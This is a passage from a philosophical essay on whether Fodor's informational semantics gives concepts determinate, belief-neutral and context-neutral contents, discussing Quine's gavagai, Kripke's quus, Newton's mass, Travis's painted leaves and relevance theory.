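Since the pattern makes the belief more likely, this average can't be higher than 0.90. Dogs could at best equal the pattern, if they produced it every time. This holds if, as Roche and Sober assume, a dog's presence makes no further difference to whether Maya forms the belief once it is settled whether the pattern occurred.

Another theory reverses the probabilities, so that the content is whatever is most probable given the belief. In the table, *dog or fox* is then more probable than *dog*. It always will be if foxes ever accompany the belief, because whenever there is a dog there is also a dog or fox. This theory may do better at ruling out retinal patterns as the content. If half the patterns in the table were front views and half were side views, each kind might have a probability of only 0.5 given the belief, which is less than the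 0.82 for dogs. A reviewer made a similar suggestion to Roche and Sober, who answer that a disjunction of all the patterns might still be at least as probable as a dog, as it is in the table.

The other theories require a probability of exactly 1, require that the belief and its object raise each other's probability, or compare the sizes of these increases. Of the eight theories (two of which are equivalent), six can exclude the fox but not the retinal pattern, one can exclude the pattern but not the fox, and one can exclude neither. Roche and Sober then combined the theories into 240 hybrids, none of which solves both problems. Half of the hybrids require a content to satisfy several theories at once, and the other half require it to satisfy at least one of several.

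This is a bad result because the tests are easy. A theory passes if it gives the right content on even one assignment of probabilities, however unrealistic. Roche and Sober also tried theories based on standard measures of correlation and mutual information, but these also failed on the retinal patterns.

They did find one formula that passes both tests. It takes the square of X's probability given the belief, subtracts the square of X's overall probability, and selects the candidate with the highest result. Nobody has explained why meaning should depend on squares. The formula also fails a slightly harder test in which dogs and foxes each make the belief more probable, as they do in the table.

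Roche and Sober don't think this makes the approach hopeless, since there are many other formulas to try. Their proofs also don't apply directly to Fodor's theory, which relies on dependence between laws, or to theories that add a biological function. But the proofs show that the obvious ways of getting content out of probabilities alone fail, even when combined.

### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

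A theory that could rule out the retinal image as what a concept refers to would still have to distinguish between things that are in the same place at the same time. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The natural translation is "rabbit", but wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on the rabbit, and anyone who points at one points at the other. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the words she translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that when different translation schemes fit all the evidence, no fact makes one of them correct rather than another. This thesis is known as the inscrutability of reference.

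Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, argue that on Fodor's conception of information, RABBIT carries the same information about rabbits as it does about undetached rabbit parts, because the two always occur together. Yet he can't say that there is only one content here, as he does with WATER and H2O, because a rabbit is not one of its own undetached parts. Whatever RABBIT is true of on one interpretation, it is false of on the other. A contributor to the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* makes the same point about cows, undetached cow parts and "cow stages" (cows as they are at a single moment), and thinks it also applies to theories based on biological function.

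Fodor (1994), in *The Elm and the Expert*, tried to solve the problem by looking at which thoughts a thinker will accept when she joins two predicates with "and". He used triangles, but Brook and Stainton retell the argument with rabbits. Suppose that Maya has the symbols RABBIT and FRONT HALF:

1. If they mean *rabbit* and *front half of a rabbit*, nothing is both, since half a rabbit isn't a rabbit.
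2. If they mean *undetached rabbit part* and *undetached part of the front half of a rabbit*, some things are both. The nose is one.
3. So if her symbols refer to parts, she should sometimes accept a thought of the form "A is a RABBIT and a FRONT HALF".
4. She never does.
5. So RABBIT means *rabbit*.

This is ingenious because it seems to avoid appealing to meaning. Whether Maya accepts a thought with a certain form is a fact about which symbols end up in her belief box.

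The argument assumes that Maya's AND means *and*. A follower of Quine could interpret "A is an F and a G" as "A belongs to a single thing that is both a whole F and a whole G". Nothing is both a whole rabbit and a whole front half, so Maya would reject the thought about the nose even if RABBIT referred to parts. Fodor can answer that a symbol means *and* if a thinker uses it in the right inferences, from P and Q to "P and Q" and back. That is plausible, since Maya's surroundings contain no instances of conjunction that could cause AND. But this answer makes AND an exception to semantic atomism.

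According to Brook and Stainton, Fodor thinks he can isolate the logic of conjunction from the rest of a person's language, so that his account is holistic only in a harmless way. They doubt this, because people reject conjunctions for different reasons. Someone who has never heard of the platypus may reject every thought of the form "A is a mammal and lays eggs", even though the two predicates are compatible in meaning. Step 4 supports the conclusion only if Maya rejects the thought about front halves because of what her symbols mean, not because of what she believes about rabbits. Separating these two reasons requires something like the analytic-synthetic distinction, and Fodor's case against molecularism depends on there being no such distinction.

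He might say that the test only reveals what RABBIT means and doesn't make it mean that. But then something else has to make RABBIT mean *rabbit*, and it can't be the causal law, which fits both interpretations. So Maya's inferences must help determine its meaning. This conflicts with semantic atomism, though it needn't make content private. People who disagree about almost everything about rabbits would still agree that half a rabbit is not a rabbit, so on this view they could share the concept.

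The test also fails to exclude other candidates. If RABBIT meant *rabbit stage* and FRONT HALF meant *stage of the front half of a rabbit*, Maya would still never accept the conjunction, because a momentary stage of a whole rabbit isn't a stage of its front half. Fodor would need a different conjunction to exclude stages, and perhaps another for each other rival. In *Fodor and the Inscrutability Problem*, Ray (1997) uses three counterexamples to argue that no appeal like Fodor's to a thinker's inferential dispositions can succeed.

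Brook and Stainton suggest that Fodor should abandon the test and broaden his idea of information. He considers only whether two things occur together, but rabbits and their parts also have different causal powers. If the powers of rabbits, rather than those of their parts, sustain the connection with RABBIT, then RABBIT means *rabbit*, and Fodor can explain this without mentioning inferences.

It isn't obvious that the powers of whole rabbits sustain the connection. When Maya sees a rabbit in the grass, the light that reaches her eye comes from an ear and part of the animal's back, and its far side makes no difference to what she sees. If the details of the causal process determine content, they seem to support the view that her concept is about the visible parts. Brook and Stainton could point out that she also recognises rabbits by how they hop, which an ear can't do by itself. But that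 reply makes content depend on how she recognises rabbits, and Fodor wants people who recognise them in different ways to share the concept.

### Triangular and trilateral

Some distinct properties necessarily belong to exactly the same things. A closed figure with straight sides is triangular (has three angles) if and only if it is trilateral (has three sides). A jeweller with better equipment could have told jadeite from nephrite, but nobody could find a triangular figure that wasn't trilateral. So if it is a law that triangular things cause Maya's TRIANGLE, it seems to be equally a law that trilateral things do, and neither law could fail without the other. Fodor's conjunction test doesn't help, because Maya should accept that a figure is both.

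If the symbol has parts, the informational theorist has a good answer. TRILATERAL might consist of symbols for *three* and *side*, and TRIANGULAR of symbols for *three* and *angle*. Sides and angles don't always occur in equal numbers. The letter V, for example, has two straight strokes but only one angle. Separate laws can therefore give SIDE and ANGLE different contents, so TRILATERAL and TRIANGULAR differ in content too.

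A toddler may recognise triangles long before she can count to three, so her TRIANGLE is presumably simple. The best answer in this case is that "triangular" and "trilateral" describe a single property. If so, TRIANGLE has only one candidate content and isn't indeterminate. A person can still wonder whether all trilateral figures are triangular, because she has two complex symbols for the property and may not have noticed that they pick out the same thing.

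A familiar objection involves a machine that sorts shapes by counting their corners and can't count sides. A figure's three angles, and not its three sides, seem to cause the machine to respond. If being triangular can cause something that being trilateral doesn't, they are two properties. An atomist can reply that the machine detects a single property by one of the two available methods, which is what atomists already say about people who recognise dogs in different ways. The reply is harder to accept if a person could have two *simple* symbols for necessarily coextensive properties that seemed to differ in content as well as in form, but TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL aren't an example of this.

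### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more general doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that Maya has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus":

**x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57; otherwise it is 5.**

When somebody asks Maya for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because she has always meant *quus* by "plus". Every sum she had done before fits both quus and addition. Kripke asks what fact about her makes the sceptic wrong.

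An informational theorist can solve the problem in this simple form. Fodor's theory depends on what *would* cause a symbol as well as what has caused it, and Maya was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. The same reply works against many strange interpretations of DOG. The content *dog on Earth or cat on Pluto* fits everything that has happened to her, but a cat on Pluto wouldn't make her think DOG if she got a good look at it.

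Kripke objects that Maya's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. If the sceptic replaces 57 with one of these numbers in the definition of *quus*, none of her dispositions favours *plus* over the revised *quus*. She is also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry in long sums, a theory that equates what she means with what she is disposed to answer implies that she means some function for which her wrong answers are correct.

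Fodor's laws hold only other things being equal, which Greenberg discusses as a response to Kripke's doubts about dispositions. With a long enough life, a big enough memory and no lapses of attention, Maya would give the sum. Kripke had said that nobody knows what would happen to a person whose brain was stuffed with that much extra matter. Fodor answered in *A Theory of Content* that physicists use the ideal gas law even though nobody knows what would happen if gas molecules were perfectly elastic.

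The comparison shows that there is nothing wrong with idealising, but not which idealisation to use. The sceptic can claim that Maya, with more memory, would go on to answer 5. It would be circular to reply that someone who meant *plus* wouldn't do this. A better reply is based on how she gets her answers. She works through the columns one at a time, carrying where necessary, and these steps are the same however long the numbers are. To compute *quus* she would need an extra step to check the size of the numbers, which her method doesn't include.

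This seems the best answer available, but it isn't purely informational. It relies on a procedure relating symbols to one another, much as the meaning of AND relied on inferences, rather than on a law by which addition causes PLUS. The sceptic can also ask why a brain that breaks down on very long sums counts as following the ordinary procedure badly rather than following some other procedure well. People usually settle that question for a pocket calculator by asking what its designer intended, but Maya has no designer.

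Kripke's remaining objection is that a disposition determines only what Maya *will* say, whereas meaning determines what she *should* say. An informational theorist can answer that there is no separate "should" to explain. If PLUS means *plus*, 5 is a false answer to 68 + 57, so anyone who wants true beliefs has a reason to avoid it.

Greenberg thinks theories of content go wrong by starting from what thinkers are disposed to do. He proposes instead that a thought involves a concept if the thinker is responsible to a standard that goes with the concept, even if she is unable to meet it. Maya could then be responsible to the standard for addition even in sums too long to finish in her lifetime. This account fits those sums better than a dispositional one does. But a naturalist would still have to explain, without mentioning meaning, what makes her responsible to the standard for *plus* and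 not the one for *quus*.

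## Whether content stays neutral when beliefs connect a concept to its object

Even if an informational theory can explain why DOG refers to dogs, and not to their parts or their appearance, the explanation may rely on what Maya believes. When she finds a chewed slipper, she thinks DOG because she believes that dogs chew slippers. If she blamed her nephew, the slipper would make her think of him instead. A holist can use cases like this against the claim that content is belief-neutral:

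1. Most concepts respond to the things they represent only by way of the thinker's other beliefs.
2. Those beliefs therefore help to decide what would cause the symbol in situations that have never come up.
3. What would cause the symbol in such situations fixes its content.
4. So the content of most concepts depends on the thinker's other beliefs.

The general argument for holism starts from the claim that inferences constitute meaning, which Fodor rejects. He can't dismiss the present argument as quickly, because its third premise is his own.

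### Seeing without a theory

The first premise would be false if people applied most of their concepts without relying on beliefs. Concepts applied through observation are the most likely candidates, but Thomas Kuhn and other philosophers of science had argued that what scientists see depends on the theories they hold. In *Observation Reconsidered*, Fodor (1984) defended theory-neutral observation against them, arguing that perceptual systems have little access to the rest of what a person believes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. If beliefs don't change how the lines look, perhaps people with rival theories can make the same observations.

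Paul Churchland replied in 1988 that cutting a perceptual system off from a person's beliefs does not make it neutral. The system may have built-in assumptions, in which case everyone has the same bias. He also argued that perception is more flexible than Fodor allowed. People who wear lenses that turn the visual field upside down are badly confused at first but eventually learn to get around. Fodor answered that practice with the lenses is not the same as adopting a theory. Churchland needed evidence that perception changes to fit what people believe, but the people wearing the lenses knew from the start that the world had not turned over.

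Fodor's answer seems right about the lenses, though Churchland's point about shared bias stands. But even winning the whole argument would have helped Fodor little against the holist. How long a line looks is a different question from whether an animal is a dog or whether a proton made a track in a detector. Jacob explains that Fodor takes only the mind's input systems to be sealed off in this way. Fodor thinks ordinary belief formation is holistic in Quine's sense, so he accepts the first premise for most concepts.

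### Holes in the sky and balls of gas

Fodor's reply, that beliefs sustain the connection without being part of the content, concerns the word "depends" in the conclusion.

An ancient observer and a modern astronomer can both have the concept STAR. The observer thinks stars are holes in a dome with fire behind it, and identifies them as points of light that keep their places relative to one another. The astronomer thinks they are balls of hot gas and identifies them by analysing their light. They agree on almost nothing about stars, yet stars cause STAR in both of them. For Fodor, content consists in that causal connection, so the two can share a content, and the observer has false beliefs about the same things the astronomer describes correctly.

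The astronomer's telescope helps explain why faint stars activate her concept STAR. Nobody thinks that her concept is partly about telescopes, or that it changes when she buys a better one. Fodor treats her beliefs about starlight the same way, as equipment that helps her respond to stars without being part of the concept's content.

Holists who wanted people to share concepts needed a theory of which differences in belief don't change meaning. Fodor's is to ignore any difference that doesn't change the connection between a concept and its object. This accounts sensibly for scientific mistakes. John Dalton, who introduced modern atomic theory to chemistry in the early nineteenth century, believed that atoms are indivisible. Verdejo, in *Understanding and disagreement in belief ascription*, argues that theories that identify concepts by how the thinker understands them cannot give an acceptable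 account of this belief. If being indivisible were part of what ATOM meant for Dalton, it is hard to see how he could have been wrong about it. On Fodor's account, Dalton's concept ATOM was connected with atoms through the weights in which substances combine, and his belief that they are indivisible was false.

This shows only that different beliefs *can* sustain the same connection. The holist can still say that they rarely sustain exactly the same one. For instance, the astronomer, unlike the ancient observer, applies STAR to the Sun.

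### Elms and botanists

Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Suppose that Maya can't either. Both kinds of tree affect her in the same way, but if she thinks "that's an elm" in front of a beech, she is wrong. Putnam argued that speakers divide up the work of using a language, and ordinary speakers rely on experts to say which trees are elms. A character in the philosophical dialogue *Disagreement and Deference* (2003) extends this idea to thoughts, so that a thought's content depends partly on the experts to whom the thinker would defer.

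This looks like a problem for Fodor. As LINGUIST List's review of *The Elm and the Expert* describes it, a person is in the same state when she thinks ELM as when she thinks BEECH, and whether her thought is true depends on the expert's ability to tell the trees apart, not her own. Maya therefore seems to be locked to *elm or beech*, if she is locked to anything.

Fodor answers that a botanist is another instrument. Maya can use a botanist to find out whether a tree is an elm, just as a chemist uses litmus paper to find out whether a liquid is an acid. If she is disposed to ask and to accept the answer, elms can trigger her concept ELM through the botanist, and beeches can trigger her concept BEECH. Fodor sees this less as a division of labour in semantics than as a use of experts to gain knowledge. The botanist contributes nothing to the content of ELM, so Maya shares that content with botanists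 and with people who consult a different botanist.

Maya can look for an expert on *elms* without already having the concept, so the account is not circular. She need only associate the symbol ELM with the sound of the English word. When she asks "Is this an elm?" and the botanist says that it is, the sound triggers ELM. Maya's symbol need not have had a content before this, although the botanist's certainly did.

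Many concepts need this kind of help. Kjøll (2010), in *Word meaning, concepts and the representation of abstract entities*, defends Fodor's theory for things nobody can see or touch, such as inflation, democracy and justice. He notes that Fodor considers the theory untenable unless some causal process accounts for how people form or use a concept. Kjøll suggests that communication is that process. People are good at working out what others intend to convey, so they can rely on one another for access to things they have never perceived. A rise in prices might cause Maya's INFLATION because statisticians measured it, a newspaper reported it and she understood the report.

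Relying on experts does have the odd consequence that Maya might seem not to know what she is thinking when she thinks about elms. Brook and Stainton point out that we often don't know what a word means, but that it is harder to accept that we don't know the contents of our own thoughts. A defender can answer that Maya does know what she is thinking in one sense, because when she thinks "I am thinking about elms" she uses the same symbol with the same content. She can't say how elms differ from beeches, but people lack that sort of knowledge about most of what they think about.

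Deference also shows a limit to neutrality. Suppose Maya's uncle calls both elms and beeches "elms", believes that botanists are frauds, and would not change his mind whatever anyone told him. Because he doesn't defer to botanists, they don't connect his ELM to elms in particular, and he has no other way to tell elms from beeches. On Fodor's account, his ELM presumably means *elm or beech*. His beliefs aren't part of that content, but the content would be different if he trusted botanists.

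### Which dispositions count?

The uncle's case is extreme, but Rupert (2000) claims in *Dispositions Indisposed* that the problem is general. He argues that the pattern of what would cause a symbol in various situations is not enough to give it the right reference. Fodor would at least have to consider the contents of the thinker's other mental states in those situations, which would mean abandoning semantic atomism.

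Given the right beliefs, a dog can fail to cause DOG and nearly anything else can cause it. If Maya believes that every animal at an exhibition is a robot, she may see a real dog there without thinking that a dog is present. If she believes that a costume party is for dogs only, a cat in a sheep costume may make her think DOG. Identifying *dog* as the content of DOG by setting aside the situations in which her beliefs mislead her would presuppose content, since a belief misleads her because of what it is about. Boghossian had similarly objected that a naturalist cannot describe in advance the circumstances in which no belief interferes, since indefinitely many could.

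Fodor doesn't have to describe those circumstances, since his laws hold only when other things are equal. Asymmetric dependence is also supposed to separate the causes that fix a concept's content from those that don't. The cat at the party causes DOG only because Maya takes it for a dog, so the law about cats in costume should depend on the law about dogs. This is a fair answer for beliefs that come and go while her usual ways of recognising dogs stay the same.

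Beliefs that are part of how someone usually identifies things are more difficult. When the ancient observer looks at the Sun, he does not think STAR. Fodor could say that the Sun *would* cause his STAR if he saw it from far enough away, and that failing to recognise it from here is like failing to notice a dog behind a wall. But that treats one of his beliefs (that stars are fixed points of light) as part of the connection and another (that the Sun is something else entirely) as an obstacle to it. If the second belief were also part of the connection, his STAR might mean *star other than the Sun*. Both beliefs are permanent and affect what causes STAR, and the causal pattern alone doesn't seem to determine which to set aside.

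Rupert's argument weakens semantic atomism more than it weakens neutrality. Suppose a theorist examines everything the ancient observer believes and concludes that his STAR means *star* after all. The observer and the astronomer would then share a content despite their differences. But the observer's other beliefs would be part of what gave his symbol that content, which atomists deny. Rupert notes that Fodor later qualified his atomism, but thinks the holistic character of dispositions still undermines the theory.

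### Concepts that need company

A second objection concerns how a thinker could acquire such a connection in the first place. Cummins (1997), in *The LOT of the Causal Theory of Mental Content*, argues that causal theories conflict with an elementary fact about perception, namely that detecting things at a distance generally requires a "theory" of them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On a causal theory, having DOG requires an ability to detect dogs.
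2. Detecting dogs requires a theory of them, for instance that they have fur, tails and four legs.
3. Having that theory requires representations such as FUR, TAIL and FOUR.
4. So a thinker must already have a system of representations before she can have DOG, and the same reasoning applies to FUR and TAIL.

The other half of Cummins's argument is meant to stop a causal theorist from replying that the theory of dogs isn't written in a language of thought. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a causal theory needs a detecting mechanism for each simple representation. A finite brain can hold only finitely many of these mechanisms, so on a causal theory people need a language of thought to think an unlimited number of thoughts.

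The regress has to stop somewhere, and there are at least two candidates. First, some representations may be innate, and Cummins and Rupert both think that a causal theory suits innate representations best. Second, it is doubtful that every "theory" in perception consists of representations. An eye and brain might respond to edges in ways that are reliable only if light usually comes from above, without containing anything that *means* that light comes from above. If some detectors work like that, a child could use the concepts they supply to learn about fur and tails, and eventually to detect dogs.

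So Cummins's argument doesn't refute the causal theory, but it makes it unlikely that a creature could have DOG and no other concept. That matters because Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, describes atomism as the view that somebody could have only one belief-content or meaning. He also attributes to Fodor the claim that one can describe the causal connection that gives a concept its meaning without mentioning any other concept.

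Louise Antony separates these two claims. In her view, Fodor and Lepore's contrast between atomism and anatomism hides the difference between what it takes to *have* a concept and what gives it its content. Her example is DEMOCRACY. No sense organ responds to democracy as such, and a device that could not draw inferences could never become selectively sensitive to it. So nobody could have DEMOCRACY as their only concept. Yet its content may still be just democracy, whatever inferences a particular person uses to recognise it. One person might recognise democracies by their elections and another by asking a political scientist. Antony calls this position "weak sociabilism".

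This seems to be the best thing for an atomist to say. The atomist then fully concedes the first premise of the holist's argument, at least for DEMOCRACY, but can still hold that people with different beliefs share the concept. Fodor's view that having one concept never requires having another also needs little change, provided he means that no *particular* other concept is required, which is all Weiskopf thought the case of CANCER could show. But the atomist cannot use Antony's distinction to answer Rupert, because it assumes there is a fact about which property a person's inferences have made her sensitive to.

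### Can a law with a mechanism constitute meaning?

Everything so far has assumed that Fodor can distinguish what constitutes content from what sustains it. Bridges (2006), in *Does Informational Semantics Commit Euthyphro's Fallacy?*, argues that informational semantics contradicts itself at about this point. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the argument has three claims that cannot all be true:

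1. For a symbol to mean *dog* just is for dogs to cause it reliably.
2. If so, no mechanism can explain why dogs reliably cause the symbols that mean *dog*.
3. A mechanism does explain this, one that involves eyes, ears and beliefs.

The encyclopedia illustrates the second claim with gold. If somebody asks why all gold has the atomic number 79, the only answer is that gold just is the element with that number; no mechanism gives gold the number.

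In 2008 Rupert challenged the first claim. He said that claims about what constitutes something have implications about what is possible or necessary, which some naturalists find objectionable, and that natural scientists don't appeal to constitutive natures. This defence may save causal theories in general, but it would undermine Fodor's case for neutral content, which relies on the claim that the law, rather than the beliefs, constitutes the content.

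He would do better to say that the first and third claims are about different facts. A piece of metal counts as the key to Maya's front door because it opens that door, so no mechanism explains why keys to her front door open it. But a mechanism does explain why *this piece of metal* opens it, since its teeth lift the pins in the lock. Likewise, Maya's eyes and beliefs explain why dogs cause a certain pattern of activity in her brain, which we can identify by its physical form. No mechanism explains why a pattern with such causes means *dog*, because having those causes is what constitutes meaning *dog*.

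Bridges's title refers to Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. One could similarly ask whether dogs cause DOG because it means *dog*, or whether it means *dog* because dogs cause it. Fodor needs the second answer, but people ordinarily give the first. They would say that Maya thought DOG because there was a dog in front of her and DOG is her concept of a dog. Bridges argues that the case for informational semantics relies on a principle about belief formation that conflicts with the theory.

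The distinction between the metal and the key gives Fodor a way to resist, but to use it he must explain why dogs cause DOG without mentioning what DOG means. He seems able to do this because on his view, as Jacob describes it, psychological laws are stated in terms of the contents of mental symbols, while the processes that implement those laws respond only to the symbols' form. Maya's belief that dogs bark can therefore help barking trigger DOG through the belief's form. The ordinary explanation is then true at the level of psychological laws but is not what makes DOG mean *dog*. This position is coherent, although it gives meaning a smaller part in explaining her thoughts than most people would expect.

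The objection doesn't give holists much support either, because they face a similar one. Luzon (2023), in *The Euthyphro Challenge in Metasemantics*, raises it against theories on which states get their contents partly from their roles in people's mental lives. Intuitively, Maya infers "that's an animal" from "that's a dog" because of what those thoughts mean. A theory on which the thoughts mean what they do because of the inference reverses that explanation.

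### What Newton meant by mass

In the cases of STAR and ATOM, there was one obvious property for people with different beliefs to be connected with. In 1973 the American philosopher Hartry Field published an example in which there are two. Isaac Newton used the word "mass" for what he took to be a single quantity. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, two quantities fit much of what Newton said about it. An object's proper mass, *m*, is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass, *M*, increases with its speed *v* relative to the observer, where *c* is the speed of light:

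**M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)**

The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, and at that speed *M* is larger than *m* by only about five parts in a billion. At 60% of the speed of light, *M* is 1.25 times *m*. Newton never dealt with anything moving nearly that fast, so whenever one quantity caused MASS in him, the other was present in almost exactly the same amount.

His beliefs don't settle which he meant, because each quantity makes one of his central principles true and another false:

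| What Newton believed | If MASS means relativistic mass | If MASS means proper mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass multiplied by velocity | True | False |
| An object's mass is the same for every observer | False | True |
| An object with more mass needs more force for the same change in velocity over the same time | True | True |

Field concluded that there is no fact about which quantity Newton's term referred to, and said that it "partially denoted" both. On his account, a sentence containing the term is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. The sentence in the third row is therefore true, and those in the first two are neither true nor false. The *conjunction* of the first two is false, however, because each reading makes one of them false, so Newton's theory as a whole was mistaken.

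John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in 1977 that Newton's term referred to proper mass. In the four-dimensional version of relativity, momentum is proper mass multiplied by a four-dimensional velocity, so proper mass can satisfy both principles. But this reply requires Newton's VELOCITY to refer to four-dimensional velocity, when it was presumably a concept of distance covered in a given time. Relativistic mass is also hard to dismiss as an artificial quantity, because it is an object's total energy divided by *c*², and energy appears in physical laws as much as anything does.

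Fodor has to say what Newton's MASS was locked to. Asymmetric dependence is little help, since nothing in Newton's experience could break the concept's connection with one quantity without also breaking its connection with the other. The theory has to rely on what Newton would have thought about a very fast object. He would have got one answer by calculating its mass from its momentum, and another by weighing it at rest and assuming that its mass stayed the same. Once he saw the conflict, he would have had to give up one of his beliefs.

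Two of his followers might agree about every question in physics that ever comes up, but differ in what they would do if they met such an object. One would keep the principle about momentum, and the other would keep the principle that mass is the same for every observer. If these dispositions count towards content, the first follower's MASS means relativistic mass and the second's means proper mass. A slight difference in their attachment to a principle has then given their concepts different contents all along, so content is not belief-neutral. If the dispositions don't count, perhaps because they concern how the followers would *revise* their use of MASS and not what causes it now, the two share a content, but it is indeterminate between the two quantities, so Fodor can keep neutrality here only by giving up determinacy.

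Dalton's beliefs about atoms also fitted more than one thing, since his belief that they are indivisible is truer of electrons than of atoms. But this belief did little to connect his concept ATOM to anything. He inferred the presence and weights of atoms from chemical reactions, and he would have detected atoms this way even if he had thought they had parts. Physicists, by contrast, use both of Newton's principles to find an object's mass. They can use the first to infer a ball's mass from a collision, and they rely on the second when they weigh the ball on the ground and use the same figure for it in flight.

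Content stays belief-neutral when the beliefs people use to identify something all lead them to the same property, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. People can still disagree about that property's other features and rely on different senses, instruments and experts. Neutrality fails when a difference in belief changes which property the symbol responds to, as Maya's uncle's distrust of botanists does. The atomist also needs a way to decide which of a person's beliefs lead her to the property and which only get in the way, without first saying what any of them mean.

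## Whether content stays the same from one context to another

Even if Maya's beliefs never changed, her words would seem to contribute differently to the truth of what she says on different occasions. Philosophers who think this happens throughout language are called contextualists. *Wittgenstein vs. semantic contextualism* defines their view as the claim that two utterances of one sentence can differ in content even when the difference doesn't come from an obviously context-dependent word such as "I" or "here".

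In Charles Travis's best-known example, a woman called Pia paints the russet leaves of her Japanese maple green. When a photographer asks for something green to photograph, she says "The leaves are green", and she seems to be right. Then a botanist asks for green leaves for a study of leaf chemistry. If Pia says the same thing to him, she seems to be wrong, although neither the leaves nor the paint has changed. John Searle gives a similar example with "cut". Somebody told to cut the grass hasn't done what she was told if she stabs it with a knife, and neither has somebody told to cut the cake if she runs a lawnmower over it.

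If concepts behave like these words, the atomist has a problem:

1. Whether GREEN applies to the painted leaves depends on the occasion.
2. The content of a simple concept is what it contributes to the truth of thoughts.
3. So GREEN makes no single contribution on every occasion.
4. So a theorist can give GREEN one fixed content only by ignoring the occasion, and then nothing settles whether it applies to the painted leaves.

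This is a problem for determinacy as well as neutrality. A content that doesn't settle the case of the painted leaves might be the same on every occasion, but only because it is always incomplete.

### Cutting cake and keeping money

Fodor answers cases like Searle's with the example of "keep", which he thinks means KEEP in both "keep the money" and "keep the crowd happy". The phrases differ, in his view, only because one involves having money and the other involves a crowd's being happy. Some linguists instead conclude from the apparent difference that "keep" is polysemous, meaning that it has several related senses.

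He could say the same about "cut". Cutting grass and cutting cake require different tools because grass and cake are different, and CUT contributes the same thing to both thoughts. On this view, the person with the lawnmower did cut the cake. She failed to do what her host wanted because the host's request conveyed more than its words meant.

That is plausible for "cut", but it doesn't help with the leaves. Pia uses the same sentence about the same leaves both times, so no other word can explain the difference. An atomist could still insist, as semantic minimalists do, that "green" makes the same contribution on both occasions. *Is Meaning Holism Compatible with Semantic Minimalism?* (Kawczyński 2017) describes minimalists as holding that sentences have a level of content that depends little on the occasion. A minimalist has to say either that the leaves are green, so Pia told the botanist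 something true but misleading, or that they aren't, so she told the photographer something false but useful. Either answer is consistent, but it is hard to see what about people's use of "green" would make one of them correct.

### Can a thought leave anything out?

Fodor's more general reply concerns the difference between sentences and thoughts. In *Language, Thought and Compositionality* (2001), he considers someone who answers a question about the time by saying "It's three o'clock". The sentence leaves out the day, the time zone, and whether it is morning or afternoon. Fodor finds it hard to imagine how the speaker's *thought* could leave these things out. He argues roughly as follows:

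1. People can think and express an unlimited number of thoughts, so either language or thought must be compositional in its own right.
2. If language were, the words of a sentence and their arrangement would determine everything in the thought that it expresses.
3. They don't, because sentences are inexplicit.
4. So it is thought that is compositional.

A sentence is inexplicit when it expresses less than the thought behind it. A thought has no further thought behind it, so it can't be inexplicit in that way. Pia therefore used one sentence about the maple to express two thoughts, perhaps that the leaves look green and that they are naturally green. The variation is then in how the English sentence is used, and her concepts can keep their contents.

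This explains how speech could vary so much while the contents of concepts stayed the same, but it doesn't prove that they do. Suppose Maya and her brother each think "I am hungry". Neither thought leaves anything out, but the mental symbol for "I" contributes Maya to her thought and her brother to his. The thoughts are also compositional, since the content of each follows from what its parts contribute on that occasion. A contextualist can say that GREEN works similarly, contributing different things to different thoughts even though each thought is complete when someone thinks it.

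To exclude this, Fodor needs the premise that a simple mental symbol has the same content wherever it occurs. This premise follows from informational semantics, which derives content from a law about a *type* of symbol. Context-neutrality is therefore a consequence of the theory and not independent support for it.

The causal facts also don't obviously point to a single law. Painted leaves may cause Pia to think GREEN when she has photographs in mind but not when she is thinking about leaf chemistry. Fodor would probably say she has two symbols, one for looking green and one for being naturally green. The contextualist can then raise the same question about each. One leaf might be green because of a harmless fungus, and another might be covered in dots of blue and yellow paint that look green only from across the garden. Whether the first is "naturally green" and whether the second "looks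 green" may again depend on why someone is asking.

Every concept has borderline cases, and these may be among them, but the original leaves don't seem borderline, since the photographer and the botanist would both answer confidently. If Fodor adds a symbol for each such difference, people will have far more concepts than their language has words. He can accept this, but it fits poorly with his view that the mental dictionary is simple and that "green" just means GREEN.

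### Aunts who are mothers

If sentences are less explicit than thoughts, hearers have to work out what speakers are thinking. Kjøll points out that Fodor never explains how people get from thoughts to sentences, and looks for an explanation in relevance theory, an account of communication by the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson. Sperber and Wilson accept atomic concepts that get their contents mainly from relations to the world, and hold that a word encodes such a concept but that a speaker may use the word to convey a different one, which the hearer builds for the occasion. Relevance theorists call the concept built for the occasion an *ad hoc* concept and mark it with an asterisk.

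Carston (2023), in *The relevance of words and the language/communication divide*, describes how this works when someone says that her aunt Jane was her real mother:

1. The hearer retrieves the atomic concept MOTHER. It gives her access to assumptions about mothers, for example that they are female parents, that people expect them to love and nurture their children, and that some of them are controlling.
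2. The speaker has just said how much she owes Jane, which makes the assumption about nurturing the easiest to bring to mind.
3. The hearer infers that Jane gave the speaker love and care, and that this did her good.
4. She adjusts the concept to fit these inferences. The result, MOTHER*, applies to some people who are nobody's parent but not to mothers who neglect their children.
5. She stops when the interpretation is as relevant as she had reason to expect.

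Some ad hoc concepts become established senses of a word, as when "drink" means an alcoholic drink. According to Carston, this is a major source of polysemy. Other ad hoc concepts last only as long as the conversation. In her example, a Mrs Hansen, who expects her children to be cheerful, tells her moody son that the boy next door is more of a Hansen than he is. No dictionary could list that sense of "Hansen". People also turn nouns into verbs on the spot, so "porched" can mean "threw onto a porch" when a boy porched the newspaper and "added porches to" when a developer porched the bungalows.

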